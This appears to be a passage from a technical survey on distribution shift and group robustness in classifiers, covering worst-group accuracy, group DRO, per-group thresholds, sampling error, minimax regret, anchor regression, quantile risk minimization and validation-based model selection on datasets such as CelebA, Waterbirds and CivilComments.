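Seo and Han's cluster-based variant lets the threshold vary from image to image. They sort the validation images into 20 clusters by the network's internal features and find the best factors for each cluster. Each test image gets the factors of the nearest cluster. As the table shows, this raised ERM's worst-group accuracy by a further 4.4 points on CelebA and 7.7 on Waterbirds. Coverage barely changed on CelebA, from 83.0 to 83.4, but on Waterbirds it rose from 76.1 to 83.4, which equals the coverage of group DRO with ordinary scaling.

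If the clusters roughly separate land from water backgrounds, the Gaussian example explains the gain. When b can differ between the two values of the shortcut, setting b = −at gives the core-only rule, which a single threshold cannot produce. A more direct version trains a small second classifier to predict the shortcut attribute and sets a threshold for each predicted value. With it, the ERM network reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.5% on CelebA and 89.3% on Waterbirds.

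Raising worst-group accuracy still lowers average accuracy. When the clustered factors are tuned for worst-group accuracy, ERM's average is 94.1% on Waterbirds and 91.5% on CelebA. Unscaled group DRO dominates the CelebA result but not the Waterbirds one. Seo and Han claim that on CivilComments, clustered ERM beats group DRO on average accuracy and has competitive worst-group accuracy. The two figures, 92.5% and 67.0%, come from separate tunings, so they do not establish that clustered ERM dominates group DRO.

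Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, study yes-or-no decisions about people, where the decision-maker's benefit is weighed against fairness between demographic groups. They prove that every Pareto-optimal rule applies a threshold to the probability of the outcome, possibly a different one for each group. This holds whether the rule comes from changing the data, changing the training or adjusting the scores after training. For some measures of fairness, the best rule selects the people below the threshold.

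Their fairness scores do not include the minimum accuracy over the four groups in CelebA or Waterbirds, but similar reasoning applies. For images with the same background, average and worst-group accuracy depend only on the accuracy for each label, and thresholds on the true probability give the best achievable pairs. A network only estimates that probability, so better training can still improve the frontier by ranking the images within each background more accurately.

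The law may also rule out separate thresholds. Fallah and colleagues note that people commonly read US lending law as forbidding different models for different demographic groups.

### Sampling error

The measured accuracy of a group with m test examples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m), where p is the group's true accuracy. The table gives this error for the smallest test group in each standard dataset, assuming a true accuracy of 87%.

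| Dataset | Smallest test group | Examples | Standard error |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CelebA | Blond men | 180 | 2.5 points |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land, waterbirds on water | 642 each | 1.3 points |
| MultiNLI | Entailments with a negation word | 886 | 1.1 points |
| CivilComments, four groups | Toxic comments with no identity | about 6,400 | 0.4 points |

The 1.2-point difference on CelebA between group DRO and clustered ERM corresponds to two of the 180 photographs of blond men. Both methods are evaluated on the same photographs, so the standard error of the difference depends on how often they disagree. If they disagreed on 20 photographs, the standard error would be about 2.5 points, and the 1.2-point difference would be too small to distinguish from chance. With the same number of disagreements, the 5.6-point difference between group DRO and ERM with ordinary scaling, which corresponds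 to ten photographs, would be a little over two standard errors.

Papers often report the variation between training runs instead. For scaled ERM on CelebA, the standard deviation over three runs was 3.3 points. Averaging more runs would reduce the uncertainty due to training but not the error from the choice of test images, because every run is tested on the same 180 images of men.

Measured worst-group accuracy is biased downward because it is the minimum of several noisy measurements. If four groups of 180 all had a true accuracy of 87%, the lowest measured accuracy would be about 84.4% on average. With 16 such groups it would be about 82.6%, or somewhat higher if the groups overlapped. The bias is negligible when one group is far below the rest, as with unscaled ERM on CelebA. It is largest for robust classifiers, whose group accuracies are close together, so their measured advantage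 is slightly too small. On Waterbirds the bias is small. Two groups of 642 with a true accuracy of 90% would lower the expected minimum by 0.7 points.

The validation set also adds noise, because it determines the threshold. Seo and Han repeated the CelebA experiment with smaller validation sets. With a tenth of the images, ordinary scaling still reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group. With 1%, it reached 79.2%, but the standard deviation between runs rose to 10.3 points. A random sample of that size, about 200 photographs, would contain only about two blond men. The clustered version, which has more factors to choose, fell to 60.4%.

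Limited training data can also move a classifier along the frontier. Fallah and colleagues study this for linear regression with two demographic groups and a single model for both. A planner chooses a weight for each group's error and fits the model to a sample. Using a limited sample can raise one group's error and lower the other's even when it raises the weighted error only slightly, so the fitted model may balance the groups differently than the planner intended. The best way to divide a fixed sample between the groups depends on how much they differ. If the two regression lines are far apart and the distribution of the inputs is unknown, samples of roughly equal size work best, even when the planner cares more about one group.

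### Which groups enter the minimum

Worst-group accuracy depends on the choice of groups. Suppose a classifier is right about 157 of the 180 blond men, or 87.2%. If 45 of these men wear hats and it is right about only 32 of them, then splitting the groups by hat lowers worst-group accuracy to 71.1%, though the classifier hasn't changed. Splitting groups can never raise worst-group accuracy, because a group's accuracy is the weighted mean of its subgroups' accuracies. If each image were its own group, any classifier that made an error would have a worst-group accuracy of zero.

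Accuracy is also harder to measure precisely on smaller groups. In the hat example, the standard error rises from 2.5 to 6.8 points. Worst-group accuracies are therefore comparable only when they are computed over the same groups, and adding groups is useful only while each has enough test examples.

Dividing images by label and attribute can still miss differences within a group. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, look for these differences by comparing three classifiers: the one under audit, one trained on data balanced by the shortcut attribute, and one that predicts the attribute itself. For each image, they map the regions that matter to each classifier. They infer a shortcut where the audited classifier resembles the attribute predictor in ways that the balanced classifier does not explain. They then cluster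 images with similar maps.

Each of five datasets, including CelebA, Waterbirds and collections of medical images, contained several such clusters. The clusters differed in their mix of groups and error rates, and some contained a large share of a classifier's errors. This suggests that the average within each of the usual four groups can combine distinct kinds of failure. The method needs labels for the shortcut attribute, so it divides known groups more finely but does not discover unknown attributes.

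### Curves for CivilComments

Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, plot tradeoff curves for the version of CivilComments with 16 overlapping groups. Their classifier is a simple linear model of word counts, which makes it cheap to retrain at many settings. They add a second term to the group DRO objective:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\times\text{group DRO loss}\;+\;\varepsilon\times\text{highest loss of any single comment}$$

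The second term guards against problems that the chosen groups do not capture. The researchers approximate this term by a smooth maximum over each small batch of comments, and leave the most unusual comments out of training so that they do not dominate it. Varying ε from 0 to 1 gives a curve, though each point requires training a new model. The table shows the points they selected by worst-group validation accuracy, averaged over 20 runs.

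| Training on CivilComments | Average | Worst group | Dominated by |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| ERM | 89.1% | 2.2% | ERM plus highest loss |
| ERM plus highest loss | 89.9% | 18.5% | none |
| Average loss on the worst fraction of the data | 83.5% | 23.0% | none |
| Duchi and Namkoong's radius method | 79.8% | 24.7% | group DRO plus highest loss |
| Group DRO | 77.0% | 45.6% | group DRO plus highest loss |
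| Group DRO plus highest loss | 82.8% | 51.6% | none |

Adding the highest loss to group DRO raised average accuracy by 5.8 points and worst-group accuracy by 6.0. Group DRO did no better when trained on the same reduced data, so leaving out the unusual comments doesn't explain the gain. Doubling the number of word features left the shape of the curves much the same, so the result isn't specific to one feature count. With a small neural network in place of the linear classifier, however, neither method was better on both measures. The new objective scored 82.9% on average and 48.5% on the worst group, while group DRO scored 85.6% and 42.5%.

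ERM's scores here could come from behaving much like a program that never predicts "toxic", which is a simpler explanation than extreme reliance on a shortcut. About 88.6% of the test comments are not toxic, so such a program would average 88.6% and score zero on the worst group, close to ERM's 89.1% and 2.2%. As on CelebA, a lower threshold for the rare class might have recovered much of the difference, but Chen and colleagues did not include a scaled ERM model in the comparison.

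A better model can also matter more than a better objective. Seo and Han trained DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, with ordinary ERM on the same dataset. It scored 92.3% on average and 54.5% on the worst group, so it dominates every model in the table. A frontier therefore describes only the models being compared, and a different kind of model can lie beyond it.

### Raising the worst group and equalizing groups

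Some papers treat a small gap between average and worst-group accuracy as a goal in itself. Chen and colleagues describe a smaller gap as fairer. By that measure, their objective and group DRO are almost tied, with gaps of 31.2 and 31.4 points, although their objective is about six points more accurate both on average and on the worst group. On Waterbirds, subsampling has a gap of 0.8 points and group DRO has a gap of 7.8, but group DRO is more accurate on the worst group.

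Wilms and Heitz connect the two goals to different theories of justice. An egalitarian score measures the difference between groups, so it improves when the better-off group does worse. Worst-group accuracy is a max-min score, a type named after the philosopher John Rawls that measures only how well the worst-off group does.

In the fairness-accuracy frontier of Fallah and colleagues, one model dominates another if neither group's error is higher, the difference between the two groups' errors is no larger, and at least one of these three quantities is strictly smaller. They call a problem group-balanced if each group has a lower error than the other group under the model that is best for it. In a group-skewed problem, one group has the higher error even under its own best model.

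A small regression problem shows the difference. Suppose the input has a mean square of 1, the true slope is 1 for the red group and 2 for the blue group, and one slope β has to serve both. The squared errors are

$$R_{\text{red}}=(\beta-1)^2+\sigma^2_{\text{red}},\qquad R_{\text{blue}}=(\beta-2)^2+\sigma^2_{\text{blue}}$$

where the variances σ² measure noise that no slope can remove.

| Problem | Slope β | Red error | Blue error |
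|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Balanced (both noise variances 1) | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| | 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Skewed (red 3, blue 1) | 0.5 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| | 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| | 2 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

In the balanced problem, a slope of 1.5 gives the groups equal errors and also minimizes the higher of the two. In the skewed problem, a slope of 1 is best for the worse-off red group, but the errors are equal only at 0.5, where both groups do worse. A slope of 0.5 is still on the fairness-accuracy frontier because no other slope gives as small a difference between the groups' errors. It would not be on a frontier of average and worst-group accuracy, and no weighting of the two errors would select it.

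Fallah and colleagues prove that their linear problem is always balanced when both groups are equally noisy. Unequal noise makes it skewed only if the difference in noise exceeds the error from using the other group's best model. In image datasets, wrong labels or obscured birds in one group could have the same effect. The classifier could then equalize accuracy only by making avoidable mistakes on the other groups.

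## Choosing one model when the test mix is unknown

A tradeoff curve rules out the dominated models but still leaves a choice among the others. Someone who knows the test mix and counts every error the same can pick the model that is most accurate on that mix. Without knowing the mix, they have to choose based on what they want to guard against.

In the Gaussian example, which of three models is most accurate depends on the agreement rate, r. The shortcut model (shortcut weight t = 1.47) has 99.3% majority and 31.9% minority accuracy, the middle model (t = 0.5) has 93.3% and 69.1%, and the robust model (t = 0) has 84.1% on both. The robust model is the most accurate when r is below about 0.62, the middle model when r is between about 0.62 and about 0.86, and the shortcut model when r is higher.

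### Four rules

The simplest rule is to pick the model with the highest average accuracy on the training mix. The worst-group rule is to pick the one with the highest worst-group accuracy. A third rule is to assign a probability to each possible test mix and pick the model with the highest expected accuracy.

The fourth rule, minimax regret, needs only the range. A model's regret at a given rate is how far its accuracy falls below that of the best available model at that rate. The rule is to pick the model whose highest regret over the range is smallest:

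$$\min_f\ \max_{r}\ \Big\{\max_{f'}\mathrm{Average}_r(f')-\mathrm{Average}_r(f)\Big\}$$

Each model's accuracy is linear in r, so its regret is highest at one end of r's range, and only the two ends need checking.

| Measure | Shortcut | Middle | Robust |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average accuracy at the training rate, 0.95 | **96.0** | 92.1 | 84.1 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 31.9 | 69.1 | **84.1** |
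| Expected accuracy, all rates from 0 to 1 equally likely | 65.6 | 81.2 | **84.1** |
| Expected accuracy, all rates from 0.5 to 1 equally likely | 82.5 | **87.3** | 84.1 |
| Maximum regret, rates from 0 to 1 | 52.2 | **15.0** | 15.2 |
| Maximum regret, rates from 0.5 to 1 | 18.5 | **6.0** | 15.2 |

Average accuracy on the training mix, worst-group accuracy, and maximum regret over the full range of test mixes each select a different model. But the middle model's maximum regret is only 0.2 points lower than the robust model's, which is too little to matter in practice.

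The full range is also very wide. At a rate of zero, every waterbird would be on land and every landbird on water. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2022) defines a similar family of test distributions, in which the link between label and shortcut can change arbitrarily while the label proportions and the look of each group stay fixed. If the correlation might disappear but will not reverse, the range narrows to 0.5 to 1. Within that range, the middle model is never more than 6.0 points below the best of the three, which makes the case for it much stronger.

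### Expected accuracy and the mean mix

Expected accuracy depends on the probabilities of the different mixes only through their mean. A fixed model's average accuracy is linear in the group proportions, so

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Average}_q(f)\big]=\sum_g \mathbb E[q_g]\,\mathrm{Acc}_g(f)$$

If the agreement rate is certain to be 0.9, the shortcut model is the best of the three, with 92.6% accuracy. If the rate is instead 1 with probability 0.8 and 0.5 with probability 0.2, the mean rate is still 0.9, so the shortcut model still has the highest expected accuracy. But there is now a one-in-five chance that its accuracy will be 65.6%, and someone who could not tolerate that outcome would need a rule other than choosing the model with the highest expected accuracy.

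Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024) argue in *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* that a person who knows nothing about the rate should not treat all rates as equally likely, because a uniform distribution is itself a precise belief and does not express ignorance. The formula supports this, since treating all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely leads to the same choice as being certain that the rate is 0.5.

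### Noisy groups and minimax regret

Some groups have errors that no classifier can avoid. If annotators mislabel a quarter of a group at random, even a perfect classifier will match only 75% of the group's labels. That group may then have the highest loss throughout training, and group DRO will give it more weight and give less to groups where improvement is possible.

*Focus on the Common Good* (2021) describes a simulation with two groups of 450 examples and one of 100. Flipping a fifth of the labels in one of the large groups made group DRO train on that group alone and give the small group no weight.

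Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose subtracting the lowest achievable loss on each distribution before comparing distributions. Their example involves estimating a mean under squared error. One distribution always produces 0.1. The other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so even the best possible estimate, 0.5, has a loss of 0.25. Only two estimates are available, 0.3 and 0.6.

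| Estimate | Loss, constant | Loss, coin flip | Highest loss | Regret, constant | Regret, coin flip | Highest regret |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | **0.03** |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | **0.26** | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

Minimizing the highest loss gives 0.6, which lowers the loss on the coin flip by 0.03 and raises it on the constant by 0.21. Minimizing the highest regret gives 0.3. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) draws the same contrast, noting that group DRO, which minimizes the highest loss, does not subtract each subgroup's unavoidable loss.

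Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, tested the idea on CelebA. They replaced the labels of half the non-blond people with coin flips, so about a quarter of the labels in the two majority groups were wrong. Group DRO's accuracy on blond men was then 28.9 points below the best achievable, while minimax regret's was 10.0 points below. Average accuracy was about the same for both, at 73.2% and 73.9%.

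With the original labels, both methods had a worst regret of 10.0 points. This is expected when the label is part of a group's definition. A classifier that always answers "blond" is right about every blond man, so the lowest achievable loss on each group is close to zero and regret is almost the same as loss. Subtracting the lowest achievable loss makes a difference only when some groups are noisier than others.

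Minimax regret also takes longer to train, because it first needs a separate ERM model for each group. In the CelebA experiment, training took about 12.5 hours in total, compared with 4.8 for group DRO. A faster method from Hastings and colleagues took 7.5 hours and did as well on the worst group with noisy labels, but its average accuracy with the original labels was about three points lower.

Rare groups also raise a statistical problem. Agarwal and Zhang prove that, with n training examples, the highest regret exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most an amount proportional to B/√n, where B is the largest factor by which any test distribution in the family multiplies an example's frequency. Covering a test set of only waterbirds on land would require a B of about 86.

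### How regret depends on the available models

Agarwal and Zhang also give an example in which minimax regret arguably leads to the wrong choice. Three models have the following losses on two distributions, with 0.51 standing for any number slightly above 0.5:

| Model | Loss on P₁ | Loss on P₂ | Highest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.9 | **0.50** |
| C | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 |

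Model C is almost as good as B on P₁ and far better on P₂, yet B has the lower maximum regret. This happens because model A's perfect score on P₁ gives both B and C a large regret there. Without A, the maximum regret would be 0.50 for B and 0.01 for C.

The same thing happens with the three Gaussian models over the full range of rates. Removing the shortcut model would lower the robust model's maximum regret from 15.2 to 9.2 points and leave the middle model's at 15.0. The minimax-regret choice would then change from the middle model to the robust model, even though the removed model was not the original choice.

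The robust model is also the best choice over the full range of rates when every weight t is allowed, including negative ones. A rule that relied entirely on the reversed shortcut would be perfect at a rate of 0, and one that relied entirely on the shortcut would be perfect at a rate of 1. The robust model's regret is 15.9 points at both ends, and any other weight has higher regret at one of them.

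Between 0.5 and 1, the result is more stable. The middle model is still the best choice if the shortcut model is excluded. If any weight can be used, the best is about 0.66, with a maximum regret of 4.9 points.

A model with low regret may still not be good enough to use, because if every available model fails on a group, they may all have low regret on it. The label noise in a group may also be avoidable. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, treat uneven label noise as a sign of systematic bias in how people annotate particular groups. Minimax regret would then discount a group's errors because its examples were badly annotated, when it would be better to correct the labels.

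### Anchor regression

Preparing for only a limited range of shifts also avoids excessive caution. If the agreement rate will not fall below 0.7, the lowest average accuracy over the range is 79.1% for the shortcut model, 86.1% for the middle model and 84.1% for the robust model, so the middle model is the best choice under a worst-case rule.

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, apply this idea to linear regression. Their method uses a variable A, the anchor, which records where each training example came from, such as the laboratory or the time period. For a coefficient b, let R = Y − bX be the prediction error. The method splits R into a part that the anchor predicts and a remainder, and puts a weight γ on the first:

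$$\min_b\ \mathbb E\big[(R-\mathbb E[R\mid A])^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\mathbb E[R\mid A]^2\big]$$

With γ = 1, anchor regression is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalizes errors that vary with the source of the data. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear causal model, the objective equals the highest expected squared error over a set of shifts, and γ controls how large those shifts can be. In one dimension, the set includes shifts up to √γ times the typical size in the training data.

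In their example, a hidden variable H affects both the input and the outcome. The input is X = A + H + noise and the outcome is Y = X + 2H + noise, where A is +1 or −1 and H and the noise terms have variance 1. If a shift of size v replaces A at test time, the expected squared error is

$$(1-b)^2v^2+(3-b)^2+(1-b)^2+1$$

The causal coefficient, b = 1, removes the term with v. Least squares gives a larger coefficient because X also carries information about H.

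| Method | Coefficient | Error at v = 1, as in training | Error at v = 1.8 | Error at v = 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | **3.67** | 4.66 | 10.33 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.10 | **4.28** | 5.33 |
| Causal coefficient (γ → ∞) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | **5.00** |

These three coefficients behave much like the shortcut, middle and robust models, but here the shift changes the input values instead of the proportions of fixed groups.

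Anchor regression protects only against shifts in directions that the anchor already produces in the training data. The causal coefficient had a higher error than both least squares and anchor regression at every size of shift when Rothenhäusler and colleagues shifted the hidden variable instead of the input.

### Quantile risk minimization

A limit on the size of the shift treats everything inside it as equally important and ignores everything outside it. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, use probabilities instead. They assume that training and test domains, such as hospitals, are random draws from the same population of domains. For a chosen probability α, they look for the model with the lowest loss limit τ that it meets in at least a share α of domains:

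$$\min_{f,\tau}\ \tau\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\{\text{loss of } f \text{ in a random domain}\le\tau\}\ge\alpha$$

Setting α to 0.5 minimizes the median loss, and setting it to 1 minimizes the worst.

Suppose all agreement rates from 0.5 to 1 are equally likely in the three-model example. An α of 0.9 then corresponds to a rate of 0.55, since 90% of the rates are higher. With 90% probability, the shortcut model's accuracy is at least 69.0%, the middle model's at least 82.4% and the robust model's at least 84.1%. The robust model is the best choice for α above about 0.76, the middle model for α between 0.28 and 0.76, and the shortcut model for α below 0.28.

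Unlike expected accuracy, this rule accounts for the spread of the rate. If the rate is certain to be 0.9, the rule selects the shortcut model at any α. If the rate is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0.5 with probability 0.2, its mean is still 0.9, but the rule selects the robust model at α = 0.9.

In practice, Eastwood and colleagues calculate the loss in each training domain, fit a smooth distribution to these losses and minimize its α-quantile. The smooth distribution can extend beyond the highest training loss. They tested the method on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs in which each camera is a domain, with 243 cameras for training and 48 others for testing.

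| Training on iWildCam | Mean loss | Loss that 90% of test cameras stay below | Highest loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile method, α = 0.90 | **0.98** | **1.81** | 4.48 |
| Quantile method, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.00 | **3.55** |

The quantile method had a lower mean loss than ERM, although it was not designed to minimize mean loss. Eastwood and colleagues suggest this may be because 48 cameras are too few to represent the population, or because the test cameras were harder than the training ones. On a dataset of molecules with almost 44,000 test domains, ERM had the lowest mean loss (0.051, against 0.053 for the quantile method at α = 0.99), but its highest loss was more than twice the quantile method's.

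On ColorMNIST, the quantile method reached 71.4% accuracy after an initial period of ERM training, close to the 72.1% of a network trained on greyscale images. Colour matched the label in 80% and 90% of cases in the two training domains but in only 10% at test time, so the test domain was clearly not drawn from the same population. α therefore has no meaning as a probability here, and the result shows only that the method can learn to ignore an unstable feature.

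Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that real domains are rarely independent draws. They propose training a system on data from 100 randomly chosen US hospitals and then deploying it in all US hospitals, where it should succeed with probability about α. New hospitals, or changes at existing ones, could still invalidate the guarantee.

### When each aim makes sense

The case for choosing a model by average accuracy on the training mix is strongest when the deployment mix is stable. At an agreement rate of 0.95, the robust model is almost 12 points less accurate than the shortcut model, and if the rate stays there, no benefit offsets its extra errors. The shortcut model remains the best of the three until the rate falls to about 0.86, so someone monitoring the mix could replace it in time. Duchi and Namkoong point out that worst-case training doesn't guarantee an advantage over ERM for shifts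 milder than the worst case.

Worst-group accuracy matters most when errors can seriously harm members of a small group. Duchi and Namkoong mention medical diagnosis, autonomous vehicles, criminal justice and credit decisions. A high average doesn't help a patient whose illness the system is likely to miss. Worst-group accuracy also makes sense as an aim when an opponent influences the test mix. If fraudsters discover which kind of transaction a detector misses, they will send more of that kind, and average accuracy will fall towards worst-group accuracy.

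Makar and colleagues emphasize another advantage of the robust model. Its accuracy is the same at every agreement rate, so a guarantee derived for one distribution also holds for the others. Someone who must promise a level of accuracy before seeing the test mix may prefer 84.1% everywhere to a higher but uncertain figure.

When the shift is only partly known, the best rule depends on what is known. Expected accuracy suits an organization that uses one model at many sites and wants the fewest total errors, provided it can estimate the average mix. Minimax regret suits a single deployment with a credible range of mixes but no probabilities for them. Quantile risk minimization needs many representative domains, but lets the user decide how often a bad result is acceptable.

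### Ethical weights and forecasts

One reason to give a minority group more weight than its share of the training data is an expectation that the group will be more common at test time. The other is a judgement that errors on its members matter more, either because they do more harm or because the group is already worse off.

Both can lead to the same model. Out of 1,000 examples at an agreement rate of 0.95, the shortcut model makes about 6 errors on the majority and 34 on the minority. The middle model makes 63 and 15, and the robust model 151 and 8. If a minority error counts as much as w majority errors, the shortcut model does the least harm when w is below about 3, the middle model when w is between 3 and about 12, and the robust model when w is higher. Weighting minority errors by w has the same effect on the choice as changing the agreement rate from r to

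$$\frac{r}{r+w(1-r)}$$

Weighting minority errors by 4, for example, turns a rate of 0.95 into an effective rate of 0.83. But a forecast and an ethical weight need different evidence. Data on future mixes could show that the forecast was wrong, which would remove the reason for using the middle model, but they wouldn't refute the view that minority errors are four times as serious. Someone who holds that view should defend it openly instead of claiming that the middle model will be more accurate in deployment, since at a rate of 0.95 it won't be.

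The two reasons can also apply together. A rate of 0.95 with a weight of 4 favours the middle model, and so does a forecast rate of 0.85 with equal weights. Combining the forecast with the weight of 4 gives an effective rate of 0.59, which favours the robust model. Combining them is right if the reasons are independent, but it counts the same concern twice if the weight was already meant to protect against a growing minority.

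As an ethical principle, the worst-group rule is extreme. It favours a model with 84.1% accuracy in every group over one with 84.0% in one group and 99% in all the others. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) calls its worst-group objective "Rawlsian", which fits the absolute priority it gives to the worst-off group. A person can choose the robust model without accepting absolute priority, because any weight above about 12 is enough here. The ethical argument also requires groups that matter ethically. Waterbirds on land are not owed special concern, so the reason for protecting that group has to be a forecast of the test mix or an interest in what the network has learned.

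Singh and colleagues argue that the people who use a model, such as doctors, and not the engineers who train it, should choose between average and worst-case performance. They therefore train a single model with an extra input, λ, which the user sets at deployment. Setting λ = 0 targets the lowest average loss over the training domains, and λ = 1 targets the lowest loss in the worst domain.

Singh and colleagues tested the adjustable model on hourly bicycle rentals, with each season of each year as a domain, and measured regret over all values of λ that a user might want. The maximum regret was 0.42 for the adjustable model, 0.66 for a model trained only for the worst case and 4.81 for one trained only for the average. They decided against letting users weight each domain freely, because such weights are hard to interpret and users might put the most weight on the easiest domains.

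## Which validation results identify the right model

Whatever their aim, people have to use validation data to judge which candidate model meets it best. There can be thousands of candidates, because every method has several settings and every training run produces a new network after each pass through the data. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried 50 combinations of settings per method and trained for 360 passes on Waterbirds, which gives up to 18,000 candidates for each method. Validation data usually come from the training distribution, so the groups on which a shortcut fails are as rare there as in the training data.

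*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method for handling new domains is incomplete without a rule for choosing among its candidate models. It compares nine methods on seven datasets under three such rules and finds that carefully implemented empirical risk minimization (ERM) matched the state of the art.

### Three criteria and the labels they need

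Selecting by average accuracy requires only class labels. Selecting by worst-group accuracy also requires the shortcut attribute of every validation example. Worst-class accuracy is a compromise that needs only class labels. It is the lowest of the class accuracies, each of which is a weighted mean over the groups in that class:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_y(f)=\sum_a P(a\mid y)\,\mathrm{Acc}_{(y,a)}(f)$$

With CelebA's training proportions, blond men make up 0.9% of the weight in average accuracy and 5.7% of the weight in blond-class accuracy. If they are the worst group, worst-group accuracy is simply the accuracy on blond men.

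Worst-class accuracy does not help identify the right model when a shortcut is wrong equally often in every class. In the Gaussian example, each class is 95% majority and 5% minority, so worst-class accuracy equals average accuracy. Selecting by either one gives the shortcut rule, even though its accuracy on the worst group is only 31.9%.

The Waterbirds training set has the same structure, with a misleading background in 5% of the images in each class, but in the validation set that share is half. On such an even mix, both criteria would select the core-only rule, so good results from either criterion on Waterbirds are weak evidence that it would work on validation data with the same mix as the training set.

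### The cost of selecting by average accuracy

Idrissi and colleagues measured how much worst-group accuracy falls when the model is chosen by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments.

| Method | Group labels used in training | Selected by worst group | Selected by average | Drop |
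|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | No | 73.5% | 57.9% | 15.6 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1% | 54.4% | 19.7 |
| Resampling to equal classes | No | 76.2% | 63.1% | 13.1 |
| Subsampling to equal classes | No | 69.6% | 45.2% | 24.4 |
| Resampling to equal groups | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% | 17.2 |
| Subsampling to equal groups | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% | 14.9 |

The mean drop across the seven methods was 16.5 points, and only one method lost more than 20, though later papers, including one by Yang and colleagues, often cite this result as a drop of over 20 points. Each method's figure is an average across datasets, so the drop on a single dataset may be larger.

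How a model was selected mattered more than which training method was used. ERM selected by worst-group accuracy scored 73.5%, higher than group DRO selected by average accuracy, even though group DRO had group labels throughout training. If only a few thousand examples can be labeled, the labels are therefore probably most useful in the validation set. On CelebA, ERM reached 79.7% on the worst group, compared with 47.8% for the ERM network that Sagawa and colleagues had tuned by the same criterion. The wider search over settings is a likely reason.

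Stopping time explains part of the drop. With group DRO and both kinds of resampling, worst-group accuracy peaked early and then declined as training continued. With subsampling to equal groups, it stayed stable, so a poorly chosen stopping time did less harm. This fits that method's small drop.

Joshi and colleagues found that model selection becomes more important as the number of groups and classes grows. It also becomes computationally demanding for methods that first infer the groups and then train on them. They reduced this computation by a factor of about 100 by evaluating the inferred groups directly.

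### Worst-class accuracy without group labels

*Change is Hard*, the 2023 study by Yang and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of selection criteria. They tested 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, and trained over 10,000 models. For each method they tried 16 random combinations of settings, picked the best on validation data and repeated the training with three random seeds.

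With no group labels at all, selecting models by worst-class accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy that was on average less than two points lower than selecting with group labels. Even so, the methods improved on ERM mainly where the dataset had a spurious correlation or a rare class. They helped little where some attribute values were rare, and not at all where test examples had attribute values absent from training.

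In a separate test, they used each criterion only to decide when to stop training, and compared the result with the best worst-group accuracy at any stopping point. The table shows the points lost on six datasets. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR contain chest X-rays, MIMICNotes contains clinical notes, and MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs.

| Dataset | Types of imbalance | Lost with average accuracy | Lost with worst-class accuracy |
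|---|---|---:|---:|
| CheXpert | Rare class, rare attributes | 30.9 | 0.4 |
| MIMICNotes | Rare class | 19.9 | 0.1 |
| CelebA | Rare class, spurious correlation | 18.6 | 5.0 |
| CivilComments | Rare class, rare attributes | 13.7 | 3.2 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Rare attributes | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| MetaShift | Spurious correlation | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Mean | | 15.0 | 1.8 |

Selecting the model by the mean of the two class accuracies worked almost as well as selecting it by the lower of the two, with a loss of 2.7 points. Selecting it by a measure of how well the scores rank examples, regardless of threshold, lost 8.4 points.

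Selecting models by worst-class accuracy improved results by 10 to 31 points on the four datasets with a rare class, but by only 4.2 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.4 on MetaShift. We would expect this pattern if the criterion mainly detects networks that predict the rare class too seldom. MetaShift is the only one of the six datasets whose sole problem is a spurious correlation, and the correlation is mild. Its smallest group has 8.6% of the training data, and ERM already classifies about 82% of its worst group correctly. The comparison therefore supports worst-class selection for rare classes, but it doesn't test the case in the Gaussian example, where a strong shortcut misleads equally in both classes.

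### Measures that fall as worst-group accuracy rises

Yang and colleagues also compared worst-group accuracy with other measures across their models. Models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have higher accuracy on group-balanced data, partly because the worst group has as much weight there as any other. They also tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a classifier's predictions of a class that are correct.

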